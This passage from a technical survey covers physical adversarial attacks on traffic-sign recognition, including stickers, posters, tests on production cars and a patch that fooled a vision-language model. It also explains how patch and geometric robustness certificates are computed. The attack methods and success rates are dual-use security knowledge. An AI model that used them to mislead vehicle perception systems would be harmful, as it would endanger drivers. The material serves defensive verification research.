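The failures followed no simple pattern. The lettering failed in five positions, four of them only 5 feet from the sign. From 10 feet away, the German network classified the stickered sign as "speed limit 80" with 98% confidence from straight ahead and 77% confidence from 30 degrees to the side, but from 15 degrees it correctly classified the sign as "stop" with 75% confidence. Results at the two ends of a range are therefore weak evidence about the middle, even when a test finds the network robust at both ends. A proof over the whole range would establish that the network is robust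 in the middle too.

Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of every frame by hand before giving it to the classifier, so the 84.8% is not the chance of fooling a car, which also has to find the sign in a larger scene. When they used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the stickers produced the intended speed limit in 70% of cases on the American network and 60% on the German one. The networks misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and any such error could endanger a driver.

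In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four people who had raised the objection about distance, reported physical objects that fool detectors as well. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, describes a construction that works on two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although it needs large changes to the image. The objection holds for patterns designed for a single view but not for patterns designed for many.

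### Tests on production cars

Most of this research used networks that the researchers could inspect. The software in commercial cars is usually secret, so an attacker has to design a pattern on another network and hope it also fools the car's. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well this works on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States.

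They concentrated on attacks that hide a sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five functions to test. They tried three published attacks on each function and designed each attack on two different networks, for a total of 30 combinations.

None of the three attacks, RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. RP2 is the detector version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. On the networks used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks hid signs about as often as the originals or more often, so flaws in the rebuilding probably do not explain the results that followed.

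The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A driver approached each sign at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign means before the car passes it. The cars displayed a new speed limit only once they were halfway past the sign.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
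|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the one car that recognised both kinds of sign. In both, the sign stayed hidden in all three runs. The success rate across all six combinations tried on that function was 33.3%. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. FTE had worked on a production car in its original paper but had no effect on any of these four cars.

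A combination that fails all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). But all 84 runs across the 28 combinations failed, so these attacks can't have a high success rate on these cars overall. It is less clear how far this extends to other cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate treats one model as representative of everything its brand sold. It also counts five brands although they tested only four, because they named a fifth to conceal which ones they had tested.

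Part of the explanation may be that many cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. Such a car needs to detect a sign only once, for a second or less, so an attack that hides the sign has to work during the whole approach. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once. If an approach has five stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in any one stretch with probability 0.5, then a hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and an appearing attack with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Averaging the success rate over frames would give 50% for both.

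When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the hiding attacks over a whole approach to the sign, the rates fell sharply, even on networks that the attacker knew in full. RP2 hid the stop sign in at least 99.9% of frames beyond 20 metres but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances but was an estimated 6.6% per approach. For SIB, the rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. These estimates multiply the rates for separate stretches of the approach as if they were independent. A sticker that works at 15 metres probably works at 17 metres too, so the true rates per approach may be higher.

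Memorising signs can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car that doesn't do it resisted all six combinations, and the car that two attacks fooled does memorise signs.

Appearing attacks have worked much better on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that resemble logos or street art but a detector classifies as signs. Two of the researchers had worked on the tests of the four cars. The team filmed posters 60 cm wide from up to 30 metres away, at several angles, in sun, under cloud and at night. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The rate for the false stop sign was 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while the rate for a false 5 km/h limit sign stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

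The researchers then drove two production cars of different brands past posters imitating a speed limit or "children crossing" sign, ten times per set-up. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. This fits the calculation for cars that remember signs, but the brands are secret, so nobody can compare the result directly with the hiding attacks. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that the poster showed a real sign. The survey result matters for a specification because a network is wrong to report a sign only if a person wouldn't see one.

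*The Outline of Deception* (2025) returns to altering real signs, with patches placed along their edges. Prints of these patterns kept some of their effect on several networks when photographed from different distances and angles. The prints were on A4 paper, which is much smaller than a road sign, so the distances tested don't correspond directly to distances on a road.

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can explain a decision in words. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes a patch that made one such model, GPT-4o, report a stop sign that wasn't there. It also presents one case in which a physical patch produced the attacker's intended answer, which shows that such an attack is possible but gives no success rate to compare with the tests on cars. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*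 (2026) studies whether patches transfer between these models. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares camera-only systems in closed-loop driving, where each action changes what the camera sees next, and calls their robustness to physical attacks "unclear". The output condition is also harder to write for these systems, because a sentence about the scene can be wrong in many ways. It may be easier to specify which driving actions are acceptable.

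### Turning the attack into a specification

For an ordinary sign detector, let P be the set of allowed patterns and V the set of allowed views. The simplest specification is:

> for every pattern p in P and every view t in V, the network's output on A(p, t) is "stop sign".

P has to state where the sticker may be and how large it is, preferably in centimetres on the sign. With the camera from the earlier example, a patch 32 pixels wide corresponds to a sticker 16 cm wide at 5 metres and 96 cm at 30 metres, which is wider than the sign. A specification that fixes the patch size in pixels therefore describes a different sticker size at each distance. The problem is smaller if the system first crops the sign and scales it to a standard size, since the sticker then fills the same share of the image at every distance.

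P also has to specify what the sticker may show. Allowing any content is the safest choice for a small region, and certificates against patches can do this without modelling a printer. Allowing any content makes no sense for a poster that covers the whole sign, because the poster could then show a genuine speed-limit sign. The poster by Eykholt and colleagues was a faint alteration of a stop sign, so a limit on how far each printed colour may differ from the original would suit it better. This limit would define a norm ball on the surface of the sign, which the camera then views from different positions.

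V has to specify ranges for distance, angle and light, and the property must hold for every combination of values in those ranges. The uneven results on the stickered stop sign show why a list of selected views isn't enough.

The last choice is whether the network has to be right in every frame or once per approach. For a car that remembers signs, the property that protects the driver from a hiding attack is:

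For every pattern p in P and every approach to the sign, the output is "stop sign" throughout at least one stretch long enough for the car to store it.

This is weaker than the requirement for every frame, so a network may satisfy it even when a verifier finds counterexamples in single frames. Those counterexamples may also involve different stickers. One might hide the sign at 10 metres and another at 20, while no single sticker does both. A verifier that checks each frame separately can't distinguish this case from one where the same sticker works at both distances, much as the toy verifier treated the same pixel as dark in one score and bright in another.

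A verifier could prove the property more simply by showing that the network gives the right answer for every allowed pattern and every view within one fixed stretch of road, because the car will then memorise the sign whichever sticker is on it. The cars with memory needed no more than a second to do this, so at 25 miles per hour the proof would have to cover only about 11 metres of the approach, and the verifier could choose the stretch where the network is most reliable. This method works against stickers that hide a sign. If a sticker makes the car read a different sign later in the approach, the outcome depends on whether the new reading replaces the old one, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. The method does not work for a false sign on a poster, because the car must avoid the error along the entire approach.

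## Certifying a network against patches

Most certificates against patches fix the patch's size but allow any content within it. Researchers have proved robustness against such patches since 2020, mostly by changing how a system uses its network and less often by analysing the network as it stands.

### The patch set

A patch replaces the pixels of an image x inside a square region r with content z and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The patch perturbation set contains every image that can be made this way, for all positions of r and all z with values between 0 and 1. It also includes patches of any smaller shape that fits inside r, because an attacker may leave some pixels in r unchanged.

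A 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image can start in any of 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 columns and any of 193 rows, so it has 193² = 37,249 possible positions. For a single position, the set of possible patched images is a box in which 3,072 values range from 0 to 1 and the other 147,456 stay fixed. The full set is the union of these boxes. It isn't convex, because the average of two images with patches in different corners has two half-strength patches, which a single patch can't produce.

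The number of positions grows roughly with the number of pixels. In an image of 448 × 448 pixels, the same patch has 417² = 173,889 positions. The number grows much faster with additional patches. In the smaller image, two patches have about 694 million possible pairs of positions, and three have about 8.6 trillion combinations. A verifier might check every position of one patch, but not every combination of positions for several.

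### Bounds for every position

Early defences tried to find the patch and remove it. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested one that smooths out sharp changes in brightness. Under a standard attack with 42 × 42 patches, it kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the attack accounted for the smoothing, accuracy fell to 14%.

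They therefore turned to proofs, using interval sums like those in the three-pixel toy network. For each patch position, every value inside the patch gets the range [0, 1] and every other value stays fixed. The verifier passes these ranges through the network and computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each other label. The image gets a certificate if all these bounds are positive at every position.

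Ranges this wide soon become useless in an ordinary network, so Chiang and colleagues trained networks to keep the bounds tight. A 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has 784 positions, and training their largest network on all of them would have taken almost 15 days, so they trained on a few positions at a time and checked every position afterwards. The best network had 30.3% certified accuracy and 47.8% ordinary accuracy. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

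### Counting votes

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense that doesn't require bounding the network. The network receives one vertical strip of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. The strip moves across the image one column at a time, wrapping around at the edge, and the network votes on the label at each position. The classifier outputs the label with the most votes.

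A patch can alter only the votes of strips that overlap it. If the patch is m pixels wide and the strips are s pixels wide, there are m + s − 1 of these. For a 5 × 5 patch and strips of 4 pixels, that is 8 of the 32 strips in a CIFAR-sized image. Suppose 25 strips vote "stop sign" and 7 vote "speed limit". At worst, the patch moves 8 votes from one label to the other, and "stop sign" still wins by 17 to 15. If the count had been 23 to 9, the patch could have turned it into 15 to 17, so the image would get no certificate. In general the lead must exceed twice the number of votes the patch can alter, here 16. (A lead of exactly 16 is enough if the rule for breaking ties favours the leader.)

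The argument holds for a network of any depth because it uses only the network's outputs. Unlike randomised smoothing, it also involves no chance, because the program can try all 32 strips.

On CIFAR-10 this raised certified accuracy to 57.58%, with 83.82% ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used strips 25 pixels wide against a 42 × 42 patch. Such a patch can alter 66 votes, so the winning class needed a lead of 132. They certified 13.9% of images, and ordinary accuracy was 44.6%.

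Strips also make the guarantee depend on the patch's shape. A horizontal line of 25 × 1 pixels has the same area as a 5 × 5 square but touches 28 of the 32 strips, which rules out any certificate. Voting with square blocks treats both directions alike, but a patch can then alter up to (m + s − 1)² votes.

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) obtains all the votes from a single run. Its system, BagCert, uses a network with small receptive fields, so each local score depends on only a small part of the image. BagCert sets each score to 0 or 1 so no single region can outweigh the rest.

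BagCert also counts votes more precisely. For each patch position, it removes the votes that the patch can reach and gives them all to the rival. If the 9 wrong votes in the earlier count of 23 to 9 are spread so evenly that any 8 neighbouring strips include at least 2 of them, a patch can take at most 6 votes from "stop sign", which still wins by 17 to 15. This more precise count typically added about 3 percentage points to a model's certified accuracy. BagCert certified 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images against 5 × 5 patches, with 86% ordinary accuracy, and processed all 10,000 images in 43 seconds.

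PatchGuard, another system from that period, combines small receptive fields with what *DetectorGuard* (2021) calls secure aggregation. It looks for a region with suspiciously large scores, masks those scores, and averages the rest. All these designs miss large shapes because they restrict the network to small regions. The best of them reached about 55% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, when unrestricted networks reached 80% to 90%.

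### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removed the restriction by masking the image instead of the scores. The masks are larger than the patch and overlap, so at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is. For a 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image, 36 masks in a 6 × 6 grid are enough to cover all 37,249 possible patch positions if each mask is 64 pixels wide and starts 33 pixels after the previous one.

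One round of masking can't settle the label. At least one mask hides the patch, but an attacker may control the other 35 predictions, and nothing shows which prediction to trust. PatchCleanser therefore works as follows:

1. Apply each mask alone. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every mask on top of it in turn. If all these two-mask predictions match the one-mask prediction, return that label.
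3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label.

To certify a clean image, the program runs the network on it with each single mask and each pair of masks, for a total of 666 combinations. If every prediction is correct, no patch can change the output.

Let A be a mask that hides the patch. The patched image under A is identical to the clean image under A, so the network gives the correct label whatever second mask the program adds. If all predictions in step 1 agree, they match the prediction under A and are correct. If some mask B gives a wrong label, adding A to B hides the patch and gives the correct label, so B fails the test in step 2. Step 2 therefore never returns a wrong label. If the correct label is in the minority, step 2 returns it because A passes the test, and if it is in the majority, step 3 returns it.

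On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% ordinary accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, about 32 × 32.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the highest reported certified accuracy for that patch size, 75.5%. It uses one round of masks that covers each patch position k times, with k = 6. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

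This figure is doubtful because the paper's four theorems prove that the masks cover every position often enough, but not that the voting rule returns the right label. For a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, its formula gives 1,176 masks, six of which hide any given patch. Suppose those six predictions and one more are "stop sign", and the attacker turns the other 1,169 into "speed limit". No label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns the majority label, which is wrong. A certificate has to exclude this case, which is also why PatchCleanser needs its second round. The best figure Lyu and colleagues quote for an earlier method is 64.9%, from MSGreedyCutout.

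Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. It allows a patch to change the label, but only if the system raises a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 73.6% on ImageNet for 32-pixel patches with one of its networks. An attacker can still disable such a system by making it warn constantly, which is a serious fault in a driverless car.

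PatchCleanser's certificates are also computed on clean, labelled test images, but a camera on the road may photograph a sign that already has a sticker. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved that earlier masking methods can't certify such a photograph if the clean version has a certificate and the patch fools the underlying network. This is because the mask that hides the patch changes the prediction, and the certificate requires all predictions to agree. MRCert combines up to four masks to avoid this problem. In a test on 500 attacked ImageNet photographs with 32-pixel patches, it certified 24.8% of those that fooled the network, while the earlier method PatchCURE certified none. On clean images, MRCert's certified accuracy was 39.5%, lower than PatchCURE's 53.4%.

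Road signs are hard to certify because their class often depends on a small symbol in the middle. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normal training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of images on a small network and 4.8% on ResNet-50. Masks over the centre hid the digits on speed-limit signs, and none of the 651 were certified on the small network.

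Training on images with random pairs of masks, often over the centre, raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and tested on 2,000 images, using only digital patches.

### Pixel groups instead of positions

The voting and masking methods certify a system built around a network. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) verify the network itself and determine the attack's location as part of a single optimisation problem.

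They divide the image into fixed groups of pixels that don't overlap. The attacker picks k groups and may change each by an L2 length of at most ε. For every group g, a variable G(g) is 1 if the attacker picks it and 0 if not. The exact problem is:

The optimisation problem is to maximise the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, where the change in each group g has L2 length at most ε · G(g), and exactly k of the G(g) equal 1.

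If the maximum is zero or less, no allowed change makes the wrong label win. Solving the problem requires writing the network as constraints. A ReLU with input a and output y satisfies

> y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ a + M(1 − z), y ≤ Mz,

where z is 0 or 1 and M is a number larger than any that can occur. Setting z = 1 forces y = a, and z = 0 forces y = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, with continuous variables for the pixels and neurons and yes-or-no variables for the ReLUs and groups. It is exact, but the solver may have to try a huge number of yes-or-no combinations.

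Nakagawa and colleagues first remove the ReLU variables. The conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and y(y − a) = 0 also define a ReLU, and they involve only products of two neuron values. The method collects all pairwise products in a matrix P, then replaces the requirement that P come from one actual set of neuron values with the weaker condition that P is positive semidefinite. This admits extra solutions, so the maximum cannot fall, and a maximum of zero or less is still a proof. The only yes-or-no variables left are those for the groups.

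Three further relaxations remove these as well. Write d(g) for the L2 length of the change in group g.

- Full-Group allows every d(g) to reach ε.
- The L2-norm relaxation limits the L2 length of the whole change to kε.
- Group-Lasso limits the sum of all the d(g) to kε.

Take three groups, with ε = 0.1 and k = 1:

| Lengths of the changes | Original set | Group-Lasso | L2-norm | Full-Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
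| 0.10, 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.07, 0.07, 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | no | no | no | yes |

All three relaxed sets contain the original, so a proof over any of them is sound. The Group-Lasso set always lies inside the L2-norm set. The Full-Group set does not, in general, contain or lie inside either of the other two, although for k = 1 it contains both. If k = 1 and the limits on pixel values are ignored, the Group-Lasso set is the smallest convex set that contains the original, so no convex relaxation of the attack could be tighter.

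In experiments on handwritten digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, with ε = 0.1, Group-Lasso raised the maximum by 0.34% on average compared with the problem with yes-or-no group variables. The L2-norm relaxation raised it by 20.76% and Full-Group by 92.82%. For the largest network in the timing test, which had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the running time fell from 115.84 seconds to 0.081 seconds.

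The main comparison used 100 full-sized (28 × 28 pixel) MNIST digits, with groups of 4 pixels and k = 1. One network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the other had three layers of 100. "Adversarial" in the table means the network was trained on attacked images.

| Network and training | ε | Group-Lasso | Bounded-MILP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20, normal | 0.02 | 86% | 80% | 79% |
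| 2 × 20, adversarial | 0.10 | 91% | 70% | 47% |
| 3 × 100, normal | 0.02 | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 × 100, adversarial | 0.30 | 69% | 0% | 4% |

In the headline result, the new method verified 91% of images and earlier methods at most 70%, but they did not prove the same property. The earlier methods are norm-ball verifiers, which allow perturbations across the whole image, so they had to rule out many changes that no patch could make. The gap therefore reflects a smaller perturbation set as well as a better method. Each proof also rules out only one chosen wrong label. On the larger network with normal training, the earlier methods verified more images despite their harder task.

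With k = 1, a verifier could also check the groups one at a time, since a 28 × 28 image has only 196 groups of 4 pixels. The relaxation is more useful when k is larger, because there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 of the 196 groups. With k = 10, Group-Lasso still verified 80% of images on the smaller adversarially trained network.

### From patches to stickers

These groups are a poor match for a sticker. An L2 budget of 0.1 lets four pixels change by 0.05 each, but turning four black pixels white requires a budget of 2. The grid is also fixed, so if the groups are 2 × 2 squares, a 2 × 2 patch across a corner of the grid overlaps four of them. Covering every patch position therefore requires k = 4, which also allows changes to four groups that are far apart. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed partition may not capture real patch shapes, and they tested only small, fully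 connected networks. The partition does make it easy to exclude places where nobody can put a sticker, such as the sky.

Certificates for arbitrary patch content fit physical stickers better. They cover faded ink, printing errors and glare on the sticker, because these change only pixels inside the certified region. The region has to be a few pixels wider than the sticker, since lens blur and demosaicing spread its edges. A sticker bright enough to change the camera's exposure alters the whole picture, which no patch certificate covers.

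Requiring robustness to arbitrary patch content can also be too strict. A single stroke of 4 × 25 pixels fits inside a 32 × 32 patch and turns the earlier "30" sign into a "90", so the patch set, like the large L2 ball, contains a sign with a different correct label.

Size is another difficulty because a sticker grows in the image as the car approaches. With the camera from the earlier example, a certificate for 32-pixel patches covers a 16 cm sticker only at 5 metres or more, and each new frame needs its own certificate. Cropping and rescaling the sign avoids this growth. The patches in the German sign test were 20 pixels wide in 128-pixel-wide images, or about 12 cm wide on a 76 cm stop sign that fills the crop.

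An attacker can also use more than one patch. According to Zhou and colleagues, neither PatchCURE nor a leading voting method could certify any 224 × 224 image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels.

### Detectors

A detector returns a list of labelled boxes, so "the label stays the same" no longer works as an output condition. Against an attack that hides a stop sign, a suitable condition is that at least one box labelled "stop sign" overlaps the real sign by a set amount.

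*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies detectors against hiding attacks, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object. It masks the image in different places, without knowing the patch's shape, size or position, and runs an ordinary detector on each masked image. Hiding is easier to prevent than misclassification because a detector doesn't have to choose a single answer. If one mask removes the whole patch and the detector finds the object in that masked image, a system that keeps every box from every masked image will report the object, whatever the patch does to the other images.

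A certificate that the detector keeps every box does not protect against false signs, which worked on production cars far more often than hiding attacks did. A certificate against false signs would need a different perturbation set as well as a different output condition, because an unrestricted patch could show a perfect picture of a stop sign.

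## Verifying rotations, shifts and scaling of an image

Turning a photograph of a stop sign by five degrees changes pixels all over the image, so a certificate against patches doesn't cover it. But a single number, the angle, determines every change. The rotated images form a curve through pixel space, and a verifier has to enclose that curve tightly enough to prove a property of the network. Since 2019, researchers have built such enclosures for rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing (slanting the image). On small images, a proof now often takes a second or two.

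### From an angle to pixel values

A program that rotates an image works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it applies the inverse rotation to find where in the original the content came from. (Working forwards would leave some new pixels empty and fill others twice.) If the centre of the image is (0, 0), the source of the new pixel (x, y) after a rotation by θ is

> (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ).

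The pixel at (x, y) in the transformed image takes its value from the point (x − a, y − b) in the original for a shift by (a, b), and from (x/λ, y/λ) for an enlargement by a factor λ.

The source usually lies between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. The most common method, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearer ones more weight. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write it as

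> value = sum over all k and l of p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|),

where (u, v) is the source and p(k, l) is the brightness of the original pixel in column k and row l. A change of contrast or brightness can follow as a last step.

In this example, the pixel at (10, 0) is 10 places to the right of the centre. The sign around it has a brightness of 0.2, except for a light horizontal stroke of brightness 0.8 in the row just below. As the image turns anticlockwise, the point from which this pixel takes its value moves down across the stroke and out the other side.

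| Angle | Source | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (10.00, 0.00) | 0.20 |
| 2° | (9.99, −0.35) | 0.41 |
| 4° | (9.98, −0.70) | 0.62 |
| 5.7° | (9.95, −1.00) | 0.80 |
| 8° | (9.90, −1.39) | 0.56 |
| 10° | (9.85, −1.74) | 0.36 |

At 4°, for example, the source is 0.70 of the way from the dark row to the stroke, so the value is 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.62. The curve has a sharp corner at 5.7°, where the source passes the middle of the stroke and the formula switches to a different set of neighbours.

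The value of a pixel far from the centre fluctuates more as the image rotates. This source moves 0.17 pixels per degree, but the source of a corner pixel in a 224 × 224 image moves about 2.8 pixels per degree, so the corner pixel's value may rise and fall several times within a few degrees. In a 28 × 28 image, the source of a corner pixel moves only about 0.35 pixels per degree.

### Keeping the pixels linked

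The simplest enclosure gives each pixel its own lower and upper bound. Between 0° and 5°, the value at (10, 0) stays in the range [0.200, 0.723]. Suppose a second pixel, on the opposite side of the centre, starts on a light stroke and leaves it at the same rate. Its range is [0.277, 0.800], and the two values add up to 1 at every angle. The ranges alone only show that the sum lies between 0.477 and 1.523, because they allow both pixels to be dark at once. If the network classifies the image as a stop sign when the sum is above 0.9, these ranges are too loose to prove that it does so at every angle.

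Linear bounds keep the angle θ, in degrees, in the calculation. The first value is 0.2 + 0.1046θ and the second is 0.8 − 0.1046θ, each with an error below 0.001. Adding them cancels θ, and the proof succeeds immediately.

Intervals can also succeed here if the verifier splits the range of angles into six pieces. Much of the work on geometric verification involves choosing between computing tighter bounds and splitting the range into more pieces.

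### Enumeration and intervals

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to check rotations by trying every distinct one, before anyone could bound a continuous range of angles. Pixel positions and brightness levels are whole numbers, so many slightly different angles give the same image after rounding. For a 299 × 299 image and angles between −2° and 2°, at most 95,496 angles are enough. The paper's program, VeriVis, only has to run the network on each image, so it also works on commercial services whose networks are secret. Across fifteen vision systems and twelve properties, including rotation, blur and brightness, it verified an average of 31.7% of the test images. The method depends on copying each value from the nearest source pixel. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and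 Vechev, 2020) points out that bilinear interpolation produces too many distinct images to try.

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) gave the first proof of robustness to rotations with interpolation. They split the range of angles and enclosed each pixel in an interval. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses much finer splits, because interval arithmetic takes so little computation that a verifier can check a very large number of pieces. The paper also trains networks to suit interval arithmetic.

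Cohen and colleagues tested the 2022 tool, FGV, on CIFAR-10 networks with and without the special training. The network with the training labelled 80.47% of the test images correctly without rotation. FGV divided the range from −10° to 10° into 100,000 pieces and certified 63.2% of the images, taking about a second for each. The network without the training had 74% ordinary accuracy, and FGV certified 23% with a million pieces. With ten million pieces, FGV took ten times as long, 443 seconds per image, and still certified 23%.

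### DeepG

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which computes linear bounds for the whole calculation from rotation angle to pixel brightness. Bounding each sine, product and sum in turn lets errors build up, as they do from layer to layer in a network. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, 90% of images could be certified using DeepG's bounds, compared with 14% using linear bounds on each operation.

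DeepG finds a lower bound for one pixel in three steps, and it finds the upper bound the same way. Balunović and colleagues illustrate the steps on a pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by up to 45°, with the angle φ in radians.

1. Sample some angles and fit a line below the sampled values. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Of all lines that stay at or below these five points, 1.07 − 0.90φ has the smallest average gap. It touches the points at 0.1 and 0.7.
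2. Bound how far the line rises above the true curve at angles outside the sample. A search finds that this violation is 0.08, to within a tolerance of 0.02.
3. Lower the line by both amounts. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a sound bound for every angle in the range.

Step 2 turns a guess from samples into a proof using a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast a function can change. If the violation at the middle of an interval is f(m) and the interval extends h to either side, the violation can't exceed f(m) + L·h anywhere inside. For the stop-sign pixel, the source moves 0.1745 pixels per degree and neighbouring rows differ by 0.6, so the brightness changes by at most 0.105 per degree. The slope of the fitted line adds to this rate. DeepG repeatedly splits the interval with the highest possible violation until the remaining uncertainty is below the tolerance.

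A standard verifier, DeepPoly, then takes the bounds for all pixels as its input set. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that DeepPoly certified with each kind of bound. The networks were small, with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Allowed change | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° either way | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0.0% | 77.0% |
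| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° either way | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 2° with shearing up to 2% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

On CIFAR-10 rotations, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images, and trying 100 random angles per image produced an error on another 10.8%, leaving only 1.4% undecided. The 87.8% is less impressive than it sounds because it excludes images that the network misclassified before rotation. When Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG on this task, it certified 65 of 100 test images.

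How the network was trained mattered as much as the bounds. For shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 12.0% of images on an ordinary network, 20.2% after training against L∞ attacks, 46.5% after training on shifted images and 77.0% after both. L∞ training alone only reduced the share of images with errors under actual shifts from 52.0% to 45.5%, so it mostly helped the proof. The slack in the linear bounds lets each pixel vary a little independently of the others. A norm ball is a decent model of this verifier error, though a poor model of a shift, and a network that tolerates such variation is easier to certify.

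In 2019, verifying larger networks was possible but slow. One example is ResNet-Tiny, which has 312,000 neurons and 83.8% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. With DeepG's bounds, 91.1% of images were certified under rotations of up to 2°, compared with 1.3% using interval bounds. Checking the network took 528 seconds per image on average, while computing the bounds took about 25 seconds.

### Bounds with a bend

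A straight line fits a pixel's value badly when the value peaks within the range of angles. As the rotation increases from 0° to 10°, the value of the pixel at (10, 0) rises from 0.20 to 0.80 and then falls to 0.36. The best single linear upper bound follows the rise and reaches 1.24 at 10°, which is above the value for white.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines per bound. At each angle, the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines, and the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines. With two upper lines, one along the rise and one along the fall, the upper bound fits this pixel almost exactly. The method splits the range at a sampled angle where a single line fits badly, then fits one line to the samples on each side. Each line must be a valid bound at every sampled angle.

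The lines are only right at the samples, so they too need a correction. Let f(θ) be the lower bound minus the true pixel value, so that a positive f is a violation. The procedure needs a tolerance ε and runs as follows:

1. Start a list with the whole range of angles as its only interval.
2. For each new interval, compute f at four evenly spaced angles and record the largest result as f_max. Then compute f_bound = f(midpoint) + L × half the width, where L limits the slope of f inside the interval.
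3. Drop any interval whose f_bound is lower than the f_max of another interval, since the largest violation can't be there.
4. If f_bound exceeds f_max by no more than ε in every remaining interval, stop and return the largest f_max, called ξ.
5. Otherwise halve the intervals that fail this test and return to step 2.

The value ξ is the largest violation the search has sampled, and the true maximum may be higher by up to the tolerance ε. The lower bound must therefore move down by ξ + ε to be sound. DeepG subtracts the tolerance explicitly, but the 2024 paper's formula for the shifted bound uses the exact maximum, which the algorithm doesn't compute. Someone who reuses the algorithm has to add ε (0.01 in the experiments) to ξ.

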